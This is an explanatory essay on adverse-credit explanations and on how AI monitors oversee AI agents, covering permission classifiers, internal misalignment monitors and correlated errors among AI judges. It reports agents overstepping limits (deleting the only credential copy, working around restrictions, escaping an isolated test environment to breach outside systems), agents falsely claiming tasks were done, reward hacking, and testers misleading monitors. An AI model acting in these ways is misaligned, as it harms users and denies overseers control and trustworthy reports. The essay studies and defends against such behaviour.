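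In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) wrote that a lender must give specific reasons for an adverse credit decision even if its model is too complex to supply them. In a 2023 circular, it added that a lender cannot tick the nearest item on the bureau's sample form if that item does not reflect the real reason. The CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should check a circular's status before relying on it. The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the circulars.

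### Two notices for the refused applicant

This notice would probably fail under both systems:

> Our automated system assessed your application using a proprietary model that combines 400 decision trees and weighs all relevant factors. Unfortunately, your score was below the level we require. A member of staff has reviewed the decision. The details of the calculation are confidential.

Regulation B does not accept a low score as a reason. The notice also falls short under the GDPR because it does not identify the data the lender used or explain how they affected the result, and the number of trees in the model is of no use to the applicant. Confidentiality might justify withholding the trees, but not everything. The sentence about staff is true but misleading, because the officer spent 40 seconds on the case and never saw the credit file.

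This one would probably pass:

> We refused your loan application on 9 June 2025 because a computer model that estimates how likely you are to repay gave you a score of 0.38, and we require at least 0.50. The facts that lowered your score most were your debt repayments, which take up 45% of your income, and the two missed payments on your credit file. With everything else unchanged, you would have reached 0.50 if your repayments had taken up 37% of your income or less, or if your file had shown only one missed payment. The model also used your income, your occupation and the length of your credit history, which were close to average and made little difference. We enclose the credit file we used and the contact details of the bureau that supplied it. If either missed payment is not yours, you can tell us and we will assess your application again. A loan officer confirmed the refusal but did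 not see your credit file. You can ask [name], who was not involved and can overturn the decision, to review it, and you may send any information you want considered. Our model and lending rules may change, so meeting these figures later does not guarantee a loan.

Before sending the explanation, the lender should run the model at a debt ratio of 37% and at several lower ones, because a score can dip again as debt falls, and save those runs in the audit trail so that a regulator can repeat them. It should also check that the explanation does not omit an influential feature such as the postcode. An American version would also need standard wording, including a statement that the law prohibits discrimination in lending and a notice of the right to a free credit report.

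The second notice gives the applicant something to do next, but it could still be inadequate. A court might want more detail about the procedure, and a lender that bought the model may lack evidence that only the provider holds.

### Should AI meet only the human standard?

Loan officers cannot describe what happened in their brains when they refused someone, and the reasons they give may be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason.

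John Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), conclude from such evidence that people may be holding algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. They argue that explanations of algorithmic decisions should resemble the reasons people give each other, not describe how the algorithm works internally.

This is a good argument against requiring the lender to explain every tree or neuron to the applicant, which neither the European judgments nor Regulation B requires. It is a weaker argument against additional testing and record-keeping, because models differ from loan officers in ways that affect how much harm a mistake can do and how easily someone can find it.

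One difference is scale. In a year of 250 working days, a prejudiced officer who decides 40 applications a day handles 10,000, while a model that decides 5,000 a day handles 1.25 million. If several lenders buy the same model, they may all wrongly refuse the same applicant.

Models are also more consistent than people, which is often an advantage. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same cases independently. The typical difference between two underwriters was 55%. Model 3.2 would give identical applicants identical scores, but it would also repeat any mistake, whereas a second officer might notice it.

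Consistency also makes testing easier. The lender can rerun the model on thousands of altered applications overnight, while an officer who remembers a file cannot judge it as if for the first time. It is therefore reasonable to require tests of a model that would be impractical for a person. This advantage is smaller for language models that give different answers to the same file, although a lender can still rerun them many times.

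Applicants can also question a person. If the applicant starts a better-paid job next month, an officer can ask for the contract and reconsider, but model 3.2 has no field for it. A language model could discuss the new job, but it might not give the real reasons it refused the loan. The officer might not either, as the stockings experiment suggests. The main benefit of speaking to a person is that they can consider new information and reverse the decision, which an officer who can only click "confirm" cannot do.

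### Whether explanations help

Explanations can increase trust without a matching gain in understanding. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne asked 127 volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple AI system. Those who saw counterfactual explanations ("if") predicted better than those who saw none, but no better than those who saw causal explanations ("because"). Volunteers still found the counterfactual explanations more satisfying than the causal ones and trusted them more.

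*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), by Mireia Yurrita and colleagues, reports a study in which 267 participants rated fairness in a loan scenario. Explanations made people rate the information they received as fairer, and a chance to contest the decision made them rate the process as fairer. The study found no evidence that human oversight changed either rating. Because participants were judging a scenario, the results do not show whether explanations help real applicants overturn mistakes.

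Explanations can also mislead the staff who review a model's advice. In experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2021), explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. But when Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 731 people maze problems with AI advice (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023), explanations reduced misplaced reliance if they made the advice easier to check than the maze was to solve. Two plausible reasons do little to help an officer check a score, but the credit file would show whose payments they were.

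Evidence from credit reports suggests that checking the underlying facts is worthwhile. For a 2012 report to Congress, the US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 consumers review their credit reports with expert help. About 26% found at least one potentially important error, 21% had a report changed after disputing it, and 13% saw their credit score change. Applicants working alone would probably find and correct fewer mistakes.

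## How one AI system monitors another

The lender's agent produces 120,000 log entries a day, more than any loan officer can read, so the lender might have a second AI system read them. An AI monitor is an AI system that reviews another AI system's inputs, reasoning, outputs or actions and flags or blocks some of them. Two error rates describe how well it works. The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags or blocks.

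### Kinds of monitor

Monitors differ in what they examine. Many review the agent's actions, such as a command to delete a file or send an email. Others check its outputs, such as a refusal letter. Some read the agent's chain of thought, which can expose a bad plan early but may leave out the real reasons for an action. Monitors can also use probes to read the model's internal activity. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), probes estimate before each step whether the agent needs a tool and how risky its next action is. The software then allows the action, sends it for review or blocks it.

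Monitors also differ in when they act. A monitor that checks each action beforehand can prevent harm, but it delays the agent and has to decide without seeing the agent's later actions. One that follows a task as it runs can detect patterns across steps. For example, the lender's agent normally opens credit files one at a time, but opening 300 for a single application would be abnormal. A monitor that works afterwards has the whole record and as much time as it needs, but the applicant may already have received a refusal letter by then.

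Finally, a monitor may be allowed to log a suspicious case, alert a person or block the action. Logging takes little effort but has no effect until someone reads the log. An alert takes up a person's time, and a block can stop legitimate work, so a monitor with more power needs a lower false positive rate.

### A check before each action

Claude Code is an agent from the AI developer Anthropic that writes and runs programs on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), users approved 93% of these requests and over time stopped paying close attention to them. Auto mode gives the job of approving actions to a classifier, a language model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

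The classifier is tuned mainly to catch honest mistakes and overreach, where an agent tries to help but does more than the user authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) defines an overreaching action as one that changes something or reads something sensitive without the user's explicit or implicit authorisation. In one of its examples, a user asked Claude Code to clean up a folder of five files, and the agent deleted all of them, including the only copy of the credentials for a live system. The lender's agent would make a similar mistake if an officer asked it to remove duplicates from an application folder and it deleted the saved credit file, which the lender would need in a dispute.

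Anthropic describes a process that works roughly like this:

1. Ordinary software lets certain actions through without a check. These include reading and searching files, which change nothing, and edits inside the project folder, which developers can review later.
2. A fast filter examines everything else. It is a language model that answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to err towards blocking.
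3. If the filter flags an action, the same model examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step.
4. If the second check also finds the action unacceptable, the software blocks it and gives the agent the reason. The agent can then look for a safer way to do the task.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and turns to the user.

The classifier works from more than 20 default rules, which cover actions such as destroying data irreversibly, turning off logging and sending internal data to outsiders. It also has to decide whether the user's request authorises the action. A request to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program) does not authorise the agent to delete them from the team's shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

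Having two stages saves time and money because most actions need only a one-word answer. It also lets Anthropic make the filter very cautious, since the second stage can correct most of its false alarms.

### Why the classifier does not receive the agent's arguments

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they can be persuasive but wrong. Suppose the lender's agent tries to email an applicant's payslips to an outside address and writes that the applicant has already agreed. The classifier might approve the email if it received that claim. Instead, it receives only the officer's request to assess the application and the command to send private documents to an outside address.

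Anthropic also removes tool results, such as the text of a web page, from the classifier's input. This protects the classifier against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI system in material it will read. A separate detector scans these results before they reach the agent and adds a warning if they look suspicious.

Removing so much leaves out information the classifier could use. If the agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found it in a database or made it up. But in Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on overreaching actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. A version that received only the agent's actions missed the fewest harmful ones but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

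A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can detect a bad intention behind an action that looks harmless, but it can miss a harmful action if the reasoning looks innocent. Anthropic's classifier can stop such an action, so Anthropic treats the two kinds of monitor as complementary.

### The results of March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code, 52 real overreaching actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

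| | False positives, real actions | False negatives, real overreach | False negatives, artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but it also raises the share of overreaching actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%.

In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For example, it treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

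The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents about nine misses out of 52. By the usual calculation, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

The false negative rate also depends on the kind of work. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the limits were not. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of the harmful ones, partly because 93 actions were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier does not review. Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the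 harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's figure of 17%, since they chose tasks that were meant to be hard. But a lender whose officers give vague instructions should expect a rate above 17%.

### Why most alarms can be false

Because harmful actions are rare, a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.4% can still block more harmless actions than harmful ones. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful. With a false negative rate of 17%, the classifier catches 83% of them, or about 8. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40. Only about one in six of the 48 blocked actions is harmful.

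In general, if p is the share of actions that are harmful, the share of alarms that are real is

p × (1 − false negative rate) / [p × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − p) × false positive rate]

The result depends heavily on p, which is known as the base rate:

| Harmful actions in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
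| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |

The same classifier would therefore look excellent on a test in which half the actions were harmful but poor in an office where almost none were. If 10 in 10,000 actions were harmful, the fast filter alone would catch about 9 but raise about 849 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 92 would be real.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens next. In auto mode, the agent usually just has to try again, so a system can still be useful when five out of six alarms are false. If a loan officer had to spend ten minutes investigating each alarm, the 48 alarms would take eight hours. People who find that most alarms are false may also start dismissing them without looking, which brings back the problem auto mode was supposed to solve.

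AI systems that search finished logs also raise many false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score without properly doing the task. However, three in five of their alarms were false.

OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agent Codex. Codex normally works in a sandbox, an enclosed area where it can do little damage, and a separate AI reviewer decides whether it may act outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. The reviewer examined the 720 that required leaving the sandbox and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Under manual approval,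 Codex would have had to interrupt someone for all 720 actions.

The seven denials don't show how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful. The reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial examples of overreach. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer and that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### Comparison with human reviewers

A false negative rate of 17% is worrying only if people would do better. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, compares the two directly. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

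The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers also became less careful as a session went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Adding the testers to the classifier would hardly have helped. They stopped only 6 of the 116 commands it let through, so the two together would have caught 943, or just under 90%. The testers stopped an even smaller share of these commands (about 5%) than of the whole set, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise.

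Anthropic ran the study on its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had no code or data of their own to lose. A developer protecting a company's customer database may read requests more carefully. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Anthropic reports only how many dangerous commands each side stopped. A reviewer who refuses everything would score 100% on that measure, so a complete comparison would also need the testers' false positive rate.

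Anthropic also found a difference in real use, among sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each step themselves. A language model graded the harm, so any bias in its grades would also affect the figures.

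Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the classifier with artificial attacks, and Anthropic improved it in response. On Apollo's attacks, including a set that Anthropic never received, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is only weak evidence that the monitor works, because just 0.09% of attempts succeeded with auto mode turned off.

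The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection.

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is the default for interactive sessions in recent versions of Claude Code. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a business runs on. The lender could apply the same rule by letting a monitor approve requests for payslips while a person approves any change to the credit database. The lender should send that person few requests, because the testers' results suggest that the fiftieth will get much less attention than the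 first.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that reviews the work of its internal coding agents after they have acted. The monitor was a language model, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking, that received everything an agent had read, written and done, including its chain of thought. By OpenAI's count, it covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The system passed the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. It found agents that tried to upload files to the public internet and others that worked around restrictions to finish a task. OpenAI had not found any that pursued goals of their own or deliberately sabotaged their work.

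These findings prove that some misbehavior occurred, but they cannot show how much the monitor missed. Suppose it finds 40 real cases. It missed 20% if there were 50 in total and 90% if there were 400, but the list of 40 would look the same either way. OpenAI cannot calculate a false negative rate without knowing the total, and a monitor that reviews real traffic cannot provide that number.

OpenAI had one comparison for the monitor's results. Employees sometimes reported misbehavior independently, and the monitor had flagged everything they reported. This is reassuring about the kinds of misbehavior that people notice, but employees and the monitor would both miss misbehavior that looks normal to them.

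One way to learn what a monitor misses is to plant cases whose answers are known, as Apollo did. This measures the miss rate for the planted cases, which may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. Another way is to examine a random sample of what the monitor did not flag. OpenAI added such a sample to the layered system it presented on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news article in Spanish, probes first scan the model's internal activity, and a language model reviews anything suspicious by reading the agent's recent conversation and reasoning. An investigating agent then reconstructs the case from the full history. For sensitive work, another automated check compares the case with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

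OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag. If the probes cleared a million conversations, this sample would contain 50,000. Four harmful cases in the sample would suggest about 80 in the million. If the sample contained none, the true number could still be as high as about 60, at 95% confidence. The estimate counts only cases that the second layer detects, so it leaves out harm that both layers miss.

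A monitor can only detect misbehavior where it is running. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on those tests. It later replayed the recorded behavior with its current monitors, which would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident, so this replay is a weaker test than an unfamiliar incident would be. A better example comes from September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later.

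*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week examination by employees of Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. They found several new vulnerabilities in the system as it existed in July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affect its working safeguards, but METR has not checked this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

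METR needed AI to investigate the Hugging Face incident as well. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyze the evidence. The investigators could not be sure that these models described the agents' behavior correctly.

OpenAI is also extending monitoring beyond its own staff. It now monitors all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, although the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

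### Agents that wrongly report success

A large language model is not always the best monitor. One common failure is false success, in which an agent reports that it has finished a task when it has not. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer that a refund of $686 is on its way when the database contains no refund.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which a program checked whether the agent had done what the customer wanted. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations and falsely claimed success in 616 of those. Advani compared two ways of detecting the false claims. One was to ask a language model to judge whether the agent had completed the task. The other was to use a small classifier that counts words and word pairs and feeds the counts into a set of decision trees, the same type of model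 as the lender's model 3.2.

Advani measured discrimination, which here means the chance that a detector rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. The small classifier scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. The best of five language models used as judges scored 0.64, even though Advani tried several sets of instructions and gave some of the judges the full task specification. The classifier took about a thousandth of a second per conversation, while a judge took about four seconds.

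The judges seem to have relied on confident language. They rated agents that wrote "successfully processed" as more successful than agents that reported failure, regardless of what had actually happened. The small classifier was trained on examples with known outcomes, so it could learn the wording that tends to accompany false claims.

Advani repeated the test on agents that used apps for email, shopping and payments, but gave the detectors only the list of actions. The detectors had to distinguish false claims of success from admitted failures. The small classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54. Under one set of instructions, another judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.27, which is so consistently wrong that reversing its ratings would have given 0.73.

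Another of Advani's comparisons exaggerates the classifier's advantage. If each detector flags the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the small classifier catches 72% of the false successes and the best judge 13%. But the published figures imply that only about 7% of the conversations in the classifier's test were false successes, compared with nearly half in the judge's test. In the judge's test, even a perfect judge flagging 10% of conversations could catch only about 21% of the false successes. The scores of 0.83 and 0.64 avoid this problem because they do not depend on how common false success is.

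The result also has a narrow scope. None of the five judges is among today's strongest models. When Advani trained the small classifier on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its score fell to 0.67. A related classifier's score recovered to about 0.8 after training on 50 to 100 examples of each kind from the new domain. When the classifier flagged 10% of conversations, half of its alarms were false, so Advani recommends using it to choose which cases people should review, not letting it act alone.

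AI judges do worse when they cannot compare an answer with the facts. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, changed one detail in an agent's first request to a tool, for instance by substituting another patient's number. This raised the agents' error rate by 22 percentage points according to a program that recomputed the correct answers, but by only 2.5 points according to a panel of three language models. The panel could compare each answer only with a description of the task, so it could not tell whether a plausible temperature or appointment was the right one.

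Language models and simpler monitors can also compensate for each other's weaknesses. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) presents a statistical monitor that follows an agent during a task and raises an alarm when the agent's behavior departs from that seen in healthy runs. In one comparison, a language-model judge caught every case in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which someone had corrupted the information it was using. The statistical monitor caught all of the corruption cases. However, it had to learn each model's normal behavior, and it did no better than guessing on a new model without retraining.

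Dubey had better results with ordinary software that recalculated the agent's total from the data its tools had returned and checked that it had made every required request. The software caught 96% of failures, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. When Dubey resumed failed runs from the last point at which the agent had gathered facts, 45% succeeded, compared with 16% when the agent just tried again.

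The lender could use this kind of check wherever it can state in advance what the agent must do. If the agent reports that it compared three payslips with the applicant's bank statements, a short program can search the audit trail for the request that opened each document and recompute the monthly income from the original payslips. This check would have caught the agent that recorded £2,100 instead of £2,700. A language model is more useful for questions that no simple rule covers, such as whether an officer who asked the agent to "sort out this file" had permitted it to write to the applicant's employer.

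## The case for letting AI oversee AI, and the objections

The argument for using AI systems to oversee other AI systems has five premises:

1. AI systems act too fast and too often for people to review what they do.
2. AI monitors catch enough of the actions that matter.
3. A monitor's errors differ from those of the system it watches.
4. People can check the monitor itself.
5. People remain responsible for the outcome.

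If all five premises are true, an organisation can leave most of the reviewing to AI without losing control of its systems. They depend on one another. A monitor that misses many harmful actions is less of a problem if a second monitor makes different mistakes, and a manager can answer for a monitor only if someone can test it.

### Human attention and rare errors

Reading everything the lender's agent logs in a day would take about 21 people a full eight-hour shift. A large lender could afford to hire them, but it would find it harder to keep them alert while they read entries that are nearly all correct. They would also often reach a harmful action long after the agent had taken it.

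Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. As an AI system becomes more reliable, its reviewers spend more of their effort on outputs that were right anyway, so an organisation has to pay them more to keep checking. Suppose that checking a loan decision properly costs an officer £2 worth of effort and always reveals the agent's mistake if there is one. The lender pays a bonus for every decision that turns out to be correct. An officer who approves everything unread still gets the bonus whenever the agent was right, so checking pays only when the agent was wrong:

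| Agent's error rate | Bonus per correct decision that makes checking worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10% | £20 |
| 1% | £200 |
| 0.1% | £2,000 |

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Under more complex accuracy-based schemes, the pay may grow more slowly, but it still becomes unaffordable as p approaches zero. The proof assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort and that nobody can fine them. Real officers may also take pride in their work or fear dismissal, though according to Wharton's summary, professional norms alone will not sustain attention. The testers who let most dangerous commands through in Anthropic's study behaved roughly in line with the theory.

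As a solution, Yin and colleagues propose that the organisation deliberately replace the AI's answer with a wrong one in a small share of cases and pay a bonus to reviewers who correct it. If the lender does this in 5% of cases and pays £40 for each planted error an officer finds, checking earns the officer an average of £2 per case (0.05 × £40), however rarely the agent makes mistakes of its own. For 500 applications a day, the bonuses would total £1,000. The lender could therefore pay people to check every final decision, though not each of the 240 steps behind it. It would also have to ensure that no planted refusal reached an applicant.

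Even an attentive reviewer can miss a mistake that doesn't show in the result. For *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh of the research institute Data & Society observed a biology laboratory that was testing AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The lead researcher, who called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong", discovered the shortcut only by reconstructing the agent's steps.

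Reconstructing those steps takes time. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. But their fieldwork shows how people can review an agent's work without reading everything. In another task, the lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right legs. Because a walking fly's legs alternate, a glance at the plot showed whether the agent was analysing the right data. The plot could not reveal every mistake, such as labels that had all shifted by one video frame.

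Passi and Singh want the firms that build agents to show users the few signs that matter in time to act on them, and the organisations that use agents to give reviewers enough time and authority. They do not conclude that AI should take over the reviewing. Their evidence comes mainly from benchmark tests in one laboratory and includes no error rates, but showing reviewers only the signs that matter would suit the lender. An officer who sees the income from each payslip next to the matching bank deposit could spot a misread figure in seconds. The first premise is therefore true of reviewing every step, but much weaker for final decisions and for checks designed for a human reader.

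### Which actions matter

The miss rates of monitors already in use range from a few per cent to well over half, depending on the task. A single rate is also a poor measure of whether a monitor catches enough, because some harmful actions do far more damage than others. Suppose the lender's agent misfiles 95 documents, which cost £20 each to correct, and leaks applicants' data five times, which costs £50,000 each time. A monitor that catches all the misfiled documents and one leak catches 96% of the harmful actions but prevents only about a fifth of the damage.

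The lender should therefore set a separate limit for each kind of action. It might accept a monitor that misses one misfiled document in five but require a person to approve any email that sends payslips outside the company.

Specialists approve of the monitoring used in 2026, with reservations. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, concludes that existing techniques largely work well for today's systems. Jordan Taylor, a researcher at the Institute, personally thinks people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately misbehave, and rates current oversight as "Not great, not terrible". The experts the Institute interviewed disagreed about whether watching and blocking AI systems' actions will be enough to prevent harm, or whether developers also need strong evidence in advance that a model is safe.

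### When two systems make the same mistakes

Suppose the lender runs two monitors, each of which misses 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of these actions. In practice the same action may be hard for both to recognise. If m is each monitor's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always coincide), the share that both miss is

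m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both miss the same action is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. Of 1,000 harmful actions, 55 get past both monitors, compared with 10 if the misses were independent. The second monitor misses 55% of the actions that the first one misses, rather than 10%, which makes it a much poorer backup.

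The same problem arises between an agent and its monitor. If the agent reads a payslip as £2,100 and the monitor reads it as £2,900, the lender knows to check the document. If both read £2,100 but the true figure is £2,700, nobody checks. It therefore matters how often two systems make the same mistake, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) set out to measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

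They started from an older measure that counts how often two models are both right or both wrong, and corrects for chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. The two correlated monitors above are both right in 85.5% of cases and both wrong in 5.5%, for a total of 91%. Their score on the measure is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

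Goel and colleagues' version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models split 51 to 49 and 49 to 51 no longer count as opposites. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. If one model gives three options 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, their agreement on that question is 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.43. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

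Nine models then judged 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. One judge, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%. The judges still preferred similar models after the researchers took accuracy into account.

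They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This is a problem for the third premise, because people will rely on AI monitors most when models are so capable that their errors are hard for people to find. The researchers did not establish why the mistakes become more similar, and they used multiple-choice questions, which are very different from an agent's actions.

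*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a larger set of models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company or built on the same design shared more errors, but accurate models made similar errors even when they shared neither. This also explains why AI judges overrate weaker models. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the wrong answer as correct.

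Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen language model to pick the best quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would have been left out. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% is not a count of mistakes, but it shows that a second model's opinion may add little.

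#### Evidence from 2026

Later studies suggest that the problem has not gone away with newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, to choose the better of two responses. Each was right in 91% to 93% of cases, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. To express what this costs, researchers use an effective number of judges:

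n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges at that correlation could not raise the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if the judges were independent. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some answers counted as wrong may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

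Having several models vote does not fix this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was correct on 98.4% of the legal questions, but their majority vote was correct on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. People also differ from one another more than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

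Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small, freely downloadable ones. If the lender pairs a strong monitor that misses 10% of harmful actions with a weak one that misses 35%, and investigates whatever either flags, a correlation of 0.07 means the pair would miss about 4.5% of harmful actions. Two strong monitors that each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.56, would together miss about 6%. In this example, the weak monitor is a better partner for the strong one than a second strong monitor, although it may also raise more false alarms.

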